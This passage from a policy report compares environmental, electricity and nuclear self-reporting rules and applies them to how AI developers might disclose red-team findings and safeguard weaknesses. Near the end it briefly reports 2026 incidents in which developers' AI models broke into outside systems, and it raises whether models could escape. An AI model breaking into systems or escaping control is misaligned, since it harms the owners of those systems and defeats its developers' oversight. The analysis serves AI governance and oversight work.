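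- corrects it within 60 days;
- takes steps to prevent a repeat and cooperates with EPA.

A company that found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions gets a 75% reduction. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm. It is only guidance for officials, so companies cannot enforce it.

Many states went further and passed audit privilege laws, which keep a company's audit documents out of court proceedings, immunity laws, which free a company from penalties for violations it finds, discloses and corrects, or both. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counts 22 states with immunity laws, 20 of which also had privilege, and four more with privilege alone. Another 17 had only a policy like EPA's. EPA objected that the states' "secrecy and amnesty" went too far, and it threatened to take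 back the enforcement powers it had delegated to them.

| | Aviation reports | EPA Audit Policy | State immunity laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Individuals, such as pilots | Companies and other organizations | Companies and other organizations |
| Protection from | Fines, license suspension and use of the report in enforcement | All or 75% of the punitive part of a fine | Penalties |
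| Main conditions | Inadvertent violation, report within 10 days | Disclosure within 21 days, repair within 60 | Disclosure and repair, usually with looser terms than EPA's |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Repeated violations, serious harm | Vary by state |

To qualify for immunity in Michigan, a facility must first tell the state which site it will audit, when, and roughly what the audit will cover (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012, *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*). The state therefore knows about the audit before anyone knows the result. An AI law could similarly require developers to register a red-team campaign before it starts if they want protection for what the testers find. The regulator would then have a record of searches as well as findings, although it would not know how hard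 the testers tried.

### What companies disclosed to EPA

EPA cited the number of companies using its Audit Policy as proof of the policy's success. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the kinds of violations disclosed, comparing about 3,400 violations in 137 completed cases from 1994 to 1999 with those that EPA's ordinary enforcement found in the same years.

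| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 600 violations. In 511 of them it had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and in the other 89 it lacked a plan for diesel fuel spills. Companies rarely disclosed illegal emissions.

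Part of the explanation may be how EPA calculates the discount. Suppose a company faces a fine *F*, a share *x* of which is the gravity component, and EPA has a probability *p* of finding the violation on its own. The company pays *F*(1 − *x*) if it discloses and expects to pay *pF* if it keeps quiet, so it gains by disclosing when *p* is greater than 1 − *x*. GTE had saved only $52,264 by breaking the rules, and the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so it gained by disclosing as long as the chance of detection was above about 2%. If half the fine had been for money saved, the threshold would have been 50%. Ignoring a leak usually saves more money than neglecting a form, so companies with the most serious violations have the least to gain from the policy.

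Lawsuits by private citizens may have had the same effect. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that a company that corrects and discloses a paperwork violation generally can't be sued over it afterward, but one that discloses illegal emissions may have to compensate people the emissions harmed. EPA could not waive those claims. Another possible explanation is that paperwork violations are cheaper to find, and the data could not show which explanation was right.

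The most important weaknesses at an AI developer are more like emissions violations than paperwork violations. A safe harbor that protects developers only from fines could produce many reports of late log reviews but few of safeguard failures that let users obtain weapon instructions.

### Whether protection made companies search more

A list of disclosures doesn't show how many audits companies ran, and companies rarely have to tell anyone that they audited. Among studies of the effects of state laws, *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Diah, 2011) comes closest to measuring how much companies look for their own violations. It uses a sample of S&P 500 companies and estimates jointly whether a company audited itself and whether its facilities complied with the Clean Air Act. This allows for the possibility that companies that choose to audit would have complied better even without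 auditing.

State privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on whether companies audited. Companies were more likely to audit if inspectors had visited them before, if they faced greater liability for toxic waste sites, or if they were large and visible. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the act.

Evans and colleagues point out that their measure of auditing came from a survey of parent companies, which is one reason for caution. A privilege law in Ohio could lead a company to audit its Ohio plants more thoroughly without changing its answer about whether it had an audit program. The study is therefore better at detecting whether the laws persuaded companies to start auditing than whether they made existing audits more thorough.

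*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) examined violations because it had no data on audits. It followed about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. Inspectors can find violations only at facilities they visit, so Stafford also modeled which ones they chose, then estimated how successive rules would change the outcome at a typical facility in New York.

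| Rules in force | Chance of an inspection in a year | Chance of a violation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| EPA Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| EPA policy and state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| EPA policy, state privilege and state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| All of these and a state policy of reduced penalties for disclosure | 22% | 12% |

The estimates for EPA's own policy are uncertain, since its effect on violations was statistically significant in only two of EPA's ten regions, and violations rose in one of those two. The pattern is clearer for state rules. Violations were less common in states with privilege or reduced penalties, but adding immunity made them slightly more common.

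Guerrero and Innes found a similar split in toxic emissions, using 22,408 observations by industry and state from 1989 to 2003. In their main estimates, privilege was associated with emissions about 16% lower and complete immunity with emissions about 12% higher. After they accounted for the effect of past emissions, the differences shrank to about 8% and 5%. They attribute the first effect to more auditing and the second to less effort by companies to prevent pollution, though they observed neither directly. Their published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), reached the same conclusion.

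These studies' findings on privilege are mixed. Privilege was associated with fewer hazardous waste violations and lower toxic emissions, but Khanna and Diah found that it was associated with worse compliance under the Clean Air Act. The studies cover different laws, periods and companies, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other, but lawmakers have little reason to count on privilege. The findings on immunity are more consistent. None of the studies found that complete immunity improved environmental performance, and one found that it did harm.

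Evidence about the companies that did disclose is more favorable. Toffel and Short found that compliance with the Clean Air Act improved at the nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. In a later working paper, they found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental toxic releases on average. Companies that were already improving may have been the most willing to come forward, and such comparisons can only partly correct for that.

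The threat of detection seems to matter at least as much as the reward. Toffel and Short cite their own earlier finding that facilities were more likely to disclose after inspections or enforcement actions, or when EPA had singled out their industry for attention. Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. But *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed under the policy in two years with 551 randomly chosen violators that had not, and found no evidence that inspections increased use of the policy.

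### Proposals for AI developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information, including red-teaming results, to government, to one another and to independent experts. It warns that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. To address this, it proposes a safe harbor that would protect developers from legal liability arising from their participation, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. Three of the paper's ten co-authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which the safe harbor would protect.

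The proposal addresses the other drawbacks of reporting separately. Commercial details about how a developer builds its models would go only to the government. Officials would see the name of the reporting company, but other developers and outside experts would not. A developer would receive safety information from rivals only if it contributed its own. Regulators would punish careless or deliberate misreporting, so the safe harbor would protect companies that report honestly but not those that report selectively.

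Kolt and colleagues propose giving the government the full, named report, so a developer deciding whether to search for weaknesses would have to trust officials to respect the safe harbor. NASA's aviation reporting program makes the same promise easier to believe by destroying its record of who reported.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors alongside a wider reporting duty, which would soften that duty, not replace it. Environmental regulators introduced their protections without arranging to count audits, so economists spent the next fifteen years inferring the effect from violations and emissions. An AI pilot could avoid this by recording each participant's red-team hours, targets and methods for a year before the protection begins, then comparing them with the same data afterward.

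According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, to the EU. The company has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute recommends stronger incentives for voluntary reports, but it attributes the lack of reporting partly to uncertainty about what the duty covers. A safe harbor would not help a company whose lawyers had concluded that no report was due, unless it also protected voluntary reports.

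### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that safe harbors excuse negligence. Stafford's model shows how this can happen. A company can spend *C* to comply with the rules. If it doesn't, it has a probability *p* of unknowingly committing a violation, which inspectors find with probability *s* and punish with a fine *F*. Under a safe harbor, a company that hasn't complied can instead pay *A* for an audit, disclose what it finds and pay a reduced fine *R* for any violation. The expected cost is *C* for complying, *psF* for doing nothing and *A* + *pR* for auditing.

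In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, compliance costs 10, *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.4 and *F* is 60. Doing nothing costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12, so the company complies and avoids violations. If the state then offers a safe harbor with a reduced fine of 12, and an audit costs 2, auditing and confessing costs 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8. The company therefore stops complying, commits some violations, and relies on the audit to find them so that it can report them.

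A less generous offer avoids this. With a reduced fine of 18, auditing costs 11. The company that can comply for 10 still complies. A company that would need 15 to comply, and would otherwise do nothing at an expected cost of 12, now audits and repairs what it finds. Any reduced fine between 16 and 20 works. A regulator seldom knows such figures, but the example explains why complete immunity could raise pollution while partial relief lowered it. In *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008), Stafford reaches a similar result for leniency in future inspections, which increases auditing and disclosure but can also replace deliberate compliance.

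If reporting a safeguard weakness protected an AI developer from all consequences, the developer might release a model with a poorly tested filter and report any gaps later. A narrower rule could bar officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them act on what they learn from inspections, employees or victims. Developers would still have a reason to build good safeguards, but reporting would be riskier for them than under full protection, because a report may prompt people to look for other evidence.

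Companies may also report strategically. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that some companies disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones or to win goodwill. Studies by Stafford and by Toffel and Short found that facilities faced fewer inspections after disclosing, so goodwill was valuable. An AI developer could similarly report hundreds of trivial jailbreaks to a regulator and gain a reputation for candor while leaving its cloud channel untested.

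The regulator can respond by choosing whom to inspect without regard to how much each company has disclosed, a rule Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest testing in a few places. But the regulator would lose useful information if disclosure is a sign of a well-run company, as Toffel and Short's results suggest. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to ignore the number of reports and consider whether they concern the most important safeguards.

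The objection about victims is harder to answer, because a privilege that keeps red-team records out of court could prevent injured people from proving that a developer knew about a weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework in which a government evaluator would test models before release but could not block their release. The paper treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for the framework's other obligations.

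A safe harbor takes nothing from anyone while a reported weakness remains unexploited, because there are no victims yet. A conflict arises if the developer leaves the weakness open and somebody is hurt. The safe harbor could therefore lapse if the developer missed a repair deadline. State privilege laws typically contain such a condition, and they do not cover information in other legally required reports. An AI law could likewise protect the report to the regulator while leaving the developer's ordinary logs available to plaintiffs. Developers would still have some fear of lawsuits, but mainly over weaknesses they had failed to fix.

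Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), shows that a regulator can preserve a firm's incentive to look for problems without requiring disclosure if fines depend on the firm's investigative effort. In one version, the regulator cuts a fine to the extent that the firm's own audit helped the regulator find the violation. Suppose an inspector has a 10% chance of finding a weakness without a red-team log and a 40% chance with one. If the fine falls to a quarter when the log led the inspector to the weakness, keeping the log does not raise the developer's expected fine. The regulator would have difficulty estimating how much the log helped.

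### Aggregate reporting

Aggregate reporting reduces the burden of each finding by removing the individual report. The US electricity industry uses a form of it for minor violations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), supervised by a federal commission, writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Utilities break these standards in many small ways, such as reviewing a list of people with access to a control room a few days late. Normally a utility would report each violation separately.

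Under NERC's self-logging program, a utility can instead record minimal-risk violations in a log. It must first convince its regional overseer that its internal controls are good enough to find, assess and correct problems. Each entry describes the violation, explains why the risk was minimal and records the repair. The overseer reviews the log periodically and normally closes the entries without a penalty. Moderate- or serious-risk violations still need individual reports.

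The regional body reviews how the utility rated each risk, which makes it harder for the utility to classify a serious finding as minor. The program still depends on the utility to find its violations and record them honestly.

Under California's SB 53, developers report each critical safety incident to the state individually, and the state publishes an anonymized summary of the reports once a year. This protects developers from publicity but not from state scrutiny, whereas NERC's log also spares utilities most of the work of reporting. The quarterly summaries of risk assessments that large developers send to the state are closer to NERC's approach, but the law does not require them to list each weakness.

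In the invented example, suppose a log entry costs the developer $0.1 million in staff time and legal review, rather than the $4 million a report costs. The expected benefit of the campaign is then 0.2 × 4.9 = $0.98 million, almost the same as with no duty.

### What a summary leaves out

A regulator that receives only summary counts can't tell how serious a weakness is, or whether it resembles one at another developer. Suppose a developer reports that it found 12 weaknesses in a quarter and fixed 11 within a week. The twelfth might be a typo that makes the filter miss a rare spelling, or a jailbreak that gets past both the model's refusals and the filter and produces instructions for a nerve agent. NERC avoids some of this problem by requiring a description of each entry instead of a count.

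Quarterly summaries would also delay reporting. A weakness that a developer finds on January 2 would appear about three months later, long after the state laws' deadlines for individual reports. Other developers might learn of it much later, from the state's annual publication, if at all. In the meantime, a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could remain unfixed in all of them.

Delay matters most for a single severe weakness. If officials learn within days that an unfixed jailbreak provides real help with a biological weapon, they can warn other developers or press the company to restrict access. A line in a table three months later would reach them too late to do either. The aviation system addresses this by removing names from urgent information and sending it promptly to the FAA.

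Anonymized summaries also work badly when there are few reports. Most of the reporting categories in the state laws require that somebody has already been harmed, so California's first summaries may contain very little. Readers could probably guess the company from a detailed summary of one loss-of-control incident, but if the state removed enough detail to prevent this, other developers would learn little. The pilot writing for CircleID argues that confidential AI reports will earn trust only if they produce lessons the public can see.

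A regulator could divide findings as NERC does, requiring a log entry for lesser weaknesses and a prompt individual report, protected by a safe harbor, for severe ones. Suppose a log entry costs $0.1 million, a protected report costs $1 million, and one finding in ten is severe. The average cost per finding is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = $0.19 million, and the expected benefit of the campaign is 0.2 × 4.81, or about $0.96 million.

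A search gets less help if every finding would be severe, because each one would need a $1 million report. A $0.4 million campaign with a 10% chance of success would then only break even, and one with a 5% chance would lose $0.2 million on average. The second campaign would still lose $0.15 million on average without any reporting duty, so removing the duty would not make searches this unpromising worthwhile for the developer. Somebody else would have to require or pay for them.

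## Credit for self-identified findings

Identification credit reduces the sanction for a developer that reports a weakness it found itself and accepts that it broke a rule. A safe harbor can limit how officials use a report, but credit leaves the report and the violation on record and reduces only the punishment. EPA's Audit Policy works partly this way, because a company that discloses a violation must still pay back what it saved by breaking the rules.

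The NRC uses identification credit when it fines nuclear companies, and it has detailed rules for deciding who counts as the finder. A plant that earns credit must still file any required licensee event report.

### How the NRC calculates a fine

The NRC rates violations from Severity Level I, the gravest, down to Level IV, and considers fines for Levels I to III. The present method dates from a revision of its enforcement policy, NRC (1995). A review team had concluded that enforcement sometimes gave companies mixed messages and should put more weight on finding problems before they caused events. Officials work through four questions:

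1. Has the NRC taken serious ("escalated") enforcement action against the company in the past two years, or in the period between its last two inspections if that is longer?
2. Does the company deserve credit for identifying the problem?
3. Was its repair prompt and comprehensive?
4. Do the circumstances justify raising or lowering the result?

Unless officials use their discretion under the fourth question, the company gets a notice of violation with no fine, with the base fine for that severity and type of facility, or with double the base fine.

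Suppose a reactor fuel factory has an alarm to warn workers of an accidental nuclear chain reaction. After maintenance, someone forgets to reconnect a detector, and for two months the alarm does not cover one room. Nothing looks wrong, so this is a silent failure. The NRC rates it Level III and accepts that it was an honest mistake. The base fine for such a factory was $12,500 in 1995, and the NRC has since raised its fines with inflation.

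| Company's recent record | Who found the dead detector | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalated action in two years | Makes no difference | Prompt and thorough | Notice, no fine |
| No escalated action in two years | Makes no difference | Slow or narrow | Notice, $12,500 |
| Escalated action within two years | The company | Prompt and thorough | Notice, no fine |
| Escalated action within two years | The company | Slow or narrow | Notice, $12,500 |
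| Escalated action within two years | An inspector, when the company should have found it earlier | Prompt and thorough | Notice, $12,500 |
| Escalated action within two years | An inspector, when the company should have found it earlier | Slow or narrow | Notice, $25,000 |

For a company with a recent escalated action, finding the problem first saves one base fine, and repairing it well saves another. For a company with a clean recent record, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recognizes good past performance by considering only the repair, unless the violation is Severity Level I or II, or is Severity Level III and willful. In those cases, it also considers who found the problem.

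A company with a clean record that fixes problems quickly pays nothing for its first Level III violation, whether its own staff or an inspector discovers it. This weakens the incentive to search. Every AI developer would begin with a clean record under a new law, so a legislature that copied this rule would give developers no identification credit for their first moderate violation.

A notice without a fine still counts as an escalated action for the next two years. If an inspector then finds another Level III violation that the company should have caught, the company owes the base fine even if it repairs the problem perfectly.

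Under the fourth question, the NRC can impose a fine where the table gives none, for example after particularly poor performance. It can also fine a company separately for each day of a violation that the company knew about and had a clear opportunity to correct but did not.

### Who counts as the finder

If the factory's own staff find the unplugged detector before it causes an event, the NRC normally gives the company credit, even if staff had missed earlier chances to find it. If those missed chances counted against the company, the faults that had gone unnoticed longest would be the riskiest to look for.

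The rules are stricter when an event reveals the problem. An event is an obvious mishap, such as a spill or a system that fails to respond when needed, or a breach of radiation limits. If radiation leaked in a room and the alarm stayed silent, the NRC would consider how easy the fault was to discover, what earlier chances the company had to find it, and how well the company traced the cause. But if the alarm stayed silent during the company's own test, the NRC would normally give credit, because the company was looking for the problem.

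In an example from the 1995 policy, a company reads its workers' radiation badges each quarter. If the readings show that it has been monitoring staff inadequately, the NRC treats the problem as self-identified. If they show that a worker received too much radiation, the NRC treats the discovery as an event, even though nobody would have known without the check.

When an inspector finds the fault, officials ask whether the company should reasonably have found it earlier. If the inspector spotted a loose plug while walking through the room, the company probably should have. If the company could not reasonably have found the fault, it gets the same credit as if it had. When a company finds a violation after an inspector raises a concern, officials must judge whether it would have done so without help, based on how specific the concern was and whether staff were already investigating.

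Credit begins at the third of the four stages of discovery, when someone recognizes that there is a problem that needs correcting. Davis-Besse's many entries about clogged filters recorded only a symptom, so they would not have counted as finding the cavity in its reactor lid.

The company has to present evidence that it deserves credit, because the NRC will not investigate the matter on its behalf. That gives companies a reason to keep good records of their searches.

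### Noncited violations

The NRC treats most Level IV violations as noncited, which means it describes them in an inspection report but sends no formal notice and requires no written reply. If the NRC has accepted a plant's corrective action program, a violation qualifies when the plant enters it in the program and restores compliance within a reasonable time. Willful violations do not qualify, nor do repeat violations that resulted from an inadequate repair and were found by an inspector.

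None of these conditions requires the plant to have discovered the violation. If an inspector finds an outdated procedure in a control room, and the plant logs and corrects it, the violation is normally noncited. A company without an accepted program gets this treatment only if it found the violation itself, and it normally receives a formal notice if an inspector finds it first.

The NRC therefore rewards the plant for having a system that catches and fixes problems. It doesn't have to settle who noticed each small fault first, and plants have less reason to argue with inspectors about it. But an accepted program can deteriorate, as Davis-Besse's did, while the plant continues to receive lenient treatment.

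The NRC can treat even a deliberate violation as noncited if the company found it and promptly reported it, a low-level employee acted alone, poor supervision did not cause it, and the company took strong remedial action. A senior enforcement official must approve each case. An AI law might apply the same rule when an engineer switches off a filter to save time.

Identification credit affects few fines at power reactors. The NRC grades most reactor violations by color, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red, and normally considers fines for them only when there were actual consequences. It added this system to its enforcement policy in 2000. The four questions still apply to reactor violations that are willful, had actual consequences or interfered with the agency's oversight, including failures to file a required report.

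The NRC took 71 escalated actions against companies and individuals in 2025, down from 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Security inspections that year produced 64 findings, two of which led to escalated action, so for most findings there was no fine that credit could have reduced.

### Old design faults

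Section 3.2 of the enforcement policy covers faults that companies introduced long ago, for instance when they designed or built a plant. One example, from the discussion of nuclear thresholds, is a diesel generator whose control panel lacked its earthquake supports. The generator would pass every monthly test, and someone would notice the missing supports only by comparing the panel with the design documents.

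The NRC may drop the fine for such a violation, at Level II or III, if it meets three conditions:

- the plant found it through a voluntary initiative;
- the plant corrects it within a reasonable time and widens the search to other faults with similar causes;
- normal tests and routine quality checks were unlikely to reveal it.

The NRC may also drop the notice if the violation is weak evidence of how the plant performs now and the operator had no earlier warning of it. Violations normally meet the first condition if they are at least three years old or date from construction. The stated aim is to encourage operators to find "subtle violations that are not likely to be identified by routine efforts" before anyone needs the equipment in an emergency.

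Dropping the notice helps a plant more than waiving the fine. A plant that finds and promptly repairs its own Level II or III violation would normally pay no fine anyway, but it would get a notice that counted against it for two years. Without the notice, a voluntary design review need not lead to a larger fine for the plant's next violation.

A related provision, section 3.3, covers violations a company finds while fixing one for which the NRC has already taken action. If the new violation has the same or a similar cause, doesn't make the original problem substantially more serious, and is fixed promptly, the NRC may waive both the notice and the fine. This can reduce the penalty for violations found in checks like the one on the second valve in the cracked-valve case.

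### Whether fear of enforcement had discouraged design reviews

The NRC's discretion for old design faults looks like a response to the problem that critics of AI reporting describe. According to an NRC account, before August 1992 its staff expected that giving officials more room for leniency would encourage plants to look voluntarily for past design, engineering and installation problems. The Commission approved the approach, and by 1995 the enforcement policy included a provision on old design issues.

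This was a forecast of how plants would respond. It implies that the staff thought enforcement might be holding some plants back, but it is not a finding that any plant had avoided a design review out of fear. The reasons given for the 1995 overhaul don't include such a finding either, since they concern mixed messages and unpredictable fines.

Events later in the decade suggest that leniency was not enough. NRC (1997) reports that after special inspections at the Millstone, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee plants, the agency wrote to every power plant operator to ask how it kept its plant consistent with its design. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, a GAO testimony, says the NRC then inspected 26 plants and confirmed that some had not kept accurate design documents. The NRC had been questioning the accuracy of plants' design information for more than ten years.

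Plant operators may have avoided voluntary reviews because leniency was too uncertain, since the NRC "may" grant it but does not have to. They may also have been unwilling to pay engineers to reconstruct decades-old documents, whatever the NRC promised about fines.

*Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, quotes GAO's conclusion that the NRC had not been aggressive enough in making plants fix long-standing safety problems. If enforcement was that weak, plants had little to fear from it, which also counts against fear as the main explanation. However, GAO was writing about known problems that plants had not repaired, and a plant might still have worried that a thorough review would find more.

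The NRC took the discouragement argument seriously enough to change its policy, but this does not show that the argument was correct or that the change led to more design reviews.

### The 2026 revision

The NRC's latest revision of the policy took effect on February 27, 2026. The Federal Register notice, NRC (2026), lists changes including new rules on lost radioactive material and new examples of violations, but none on identification credit or old design faults. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), which lists the July updates to the staff's instructions, does not mention either topic.

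The revision may still have changed some details. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that the revision clarified how the NRC applies credit for identification and for prompt repair. The marked-up draft attached to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025) adds information from manufacturers and the industry to the earlier opportunities that can count against a company. It also measures the promptness of a repair from the date the company first became aware of the problem, whoever identified it. The Commission approved the revision subject to edits (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025), so the final wording may differ.

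The draft's passage on promptness would close a gap in the August 2025 text. Suppose an engineer at the fuel factory notices the unplugged detector on March 1 and does nothing. An inspector finds it on May 1, and the factory reconnects it two days later. Under the August 2025 text, the NRC would normally count the repair time from the inspector's warning, which makes it two days, whereas the draft would count from March 1, which makes it two months.

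The new policy took effect more than five years after the NRC asked for public comments in December 2020. NRC staff usually draft significant revisions every five to six years (Dorman, 2024, *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*). An AI regulator would need to update its examples much more often, because developers replace their models and safeguards every few months.

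### An underlying violation to discount

Credit can reduce a penalty only if the weakness is itself a violation. The NRC can reduce the fine for a broken alarm because its rules require a working one. Under the three state AI laws, a newly discovered jailbreak usually isn't a violation, so there is no fine to reduce.

The main exception is a weakness that breaks a promise in a large developer's safety framework. An attorney general could seek a smaller fine if the developer found the weakness itself. With a base fine of $500,000, the NRC's three outcomes would fit within California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But this credit would apply only to promises that developers chose to make, and a cautious developer could promise less.

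A legislature could instead require certain safeguards, such as a filter on every route to the model. But this would create a new fine for weaknesses that are currently legal, and so a new reason not to look for them. The credit would have to cancel that effect before it could encourage more searching.

### Proof that the developer was searching

An AI regulator could follow the NRC and make the developer prove that a finding came from its own search. The proof could be a dated record of what the testers were looking for. If developers had to register testing campaigns in advance, as Michigan requires for environmental audits that earn immunity, they couldn't easily invent a search after the fact.

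Tips from outsiders complicate the question of credit. A developer might receive a researcher's warning about a jailbreak, run its own test the next day and claim the discovery. The NRC's approach to mixed cases would help, because officials could compare the dates and ask whether the red team was already working on that attack. A regulator should probably count findings from a bug bounty program as the developer's own, since the developer pays outsiders to search.

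The incidents of 2026 show how the NRC's categories might apply if a law had made the underlying failures violations. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only after they had happened, much as a badge reading reveals an overexposure. The regulator might therefore class the discovery as an event. Anthropic would still have a good case for credit, because it began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the NRC does not normally count a warning from elsewhere in the industry against a company that acts on it within a reasonable time.

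OpenAI's case for credit over the Hugging Face break-in would be weaker. It could argue that the break-in happened during a test it was running, but the test measured hacking skill, not whether the models could escape. It also missed earlier opportunities, since two of its teams saw warning signs before the break-in.

### A test of prompt repair

If a company's corrective action is not prompt and comprehensive, the NRC normally fines it at least the base amount, even if the company found the problem itself. The company must restore safety immediately and then prevent similar violations, and officials consider whether it has checked its other sites for the same fault.

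This is easy to apply to a filter that has stopped running. The developer could restore the filter or close the channel within hours. It would then check every other channel for the same mistake and add a daily test to catch a repeat. A rule like section 3.3 could protect the developer from further fines for any gaps it found in that check.

Jailbreak repairs are harder to judge, because a developer can block one prompt and leave hundreds of variations that still work. The regulator could instead measure how much a repair lowers the jailbreak's success rate. For example, testers might write 200 new variations and find that 150 work before the repair and 10 afterward. The regulator could set a maximum success rate in advance and require the developer to repeat the test a month later with fresh variations.

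### Easy finds

Critics can object that credit rewards the easiest discoveries. For a serious violation, the NRC gives the same credit to a company that found it by glancing at an alarm panel as to one that found it through months of analysis. A developer with a limited red-team budget would earn more credit per dollar by checking for filters that have stopped working than by looking for a new kind of attack. Most violations that companies disclosed under EPA's Audit Policy, as noted earlier, concerned reporting and record-keeping.

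Easy finds still have value, since a simple check would have caught Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, but looking for them becomes a problem when it displaces harder searches. Section 3.2 partly addresses this, because the NRC will drop the notice as well as the fine only for old faults that routine checks would probably miss. An AI law could similarly give ordinary credit for weaknesses found in required tests and better terms for those that such tests would miss. The regulator would first need a list of required tests to tell which discoveries went beyond them.

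### Small fines

Credit cannot be worth more than the fine it reduces, and nuclear fines are modest. The maximum in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to the regulatory tracker PRIA (*Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*, 2026). A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in a little over nine hours. Avoiding a shutdown is probably a much stronger reason for a plant to look for faults.

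AI developers face a similar imbalance. In the invented example, a $0.4 million red-teaming campaign has a 20% chance of finding a weakness. Finding it is worth $5 million to the developer, but reporting it costs $4 million. Suppose the weakness is also a violation that carries a $1 million fine, and an outsider would expose it 30% of the time if the developer did not look. For simplicity, exposure costs the developer nothing beyond the fine.

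| Rule | Expected benefit of the campaign |
|---|---|
| No fine for the weakness | 0.2 × (5 − 4) = $0.2 million |
| Fine whoever finds it | 0.2 × (5 − 4 − 1 + 0.3) = $0.06 million |
| Fine, but none if the developer finds and fixes it | 0.2 × (5 − 4 + 0.3) = $0.26 million |

The fine without credit makes the campaign much less attractive. With full credit, the campaign is worth more than it would be with no fine, because searching also removes the risk that someone else will expose the violation. But the expected benefit is still below $0.4 million, so the developer cancels the campaign under all three rules.

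The fine would have to exceed about $3.3 million for credit alone to change the decision. That is slightly more than the $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois. If the chance of exposure were 10% instead of 30%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million.

Combined with other protections, credit can still determine whether a developer runs a campaign. If confidentiality and legal protection cut the cost of reporting from $4 million to $3 million, the developer would run the campaign with full credit, when its expected benefit would be 0.2 × (5 − 3 + 0.3) = $0.46 million, but cancel it without credit, when the expected benefit would be $0.26 million.
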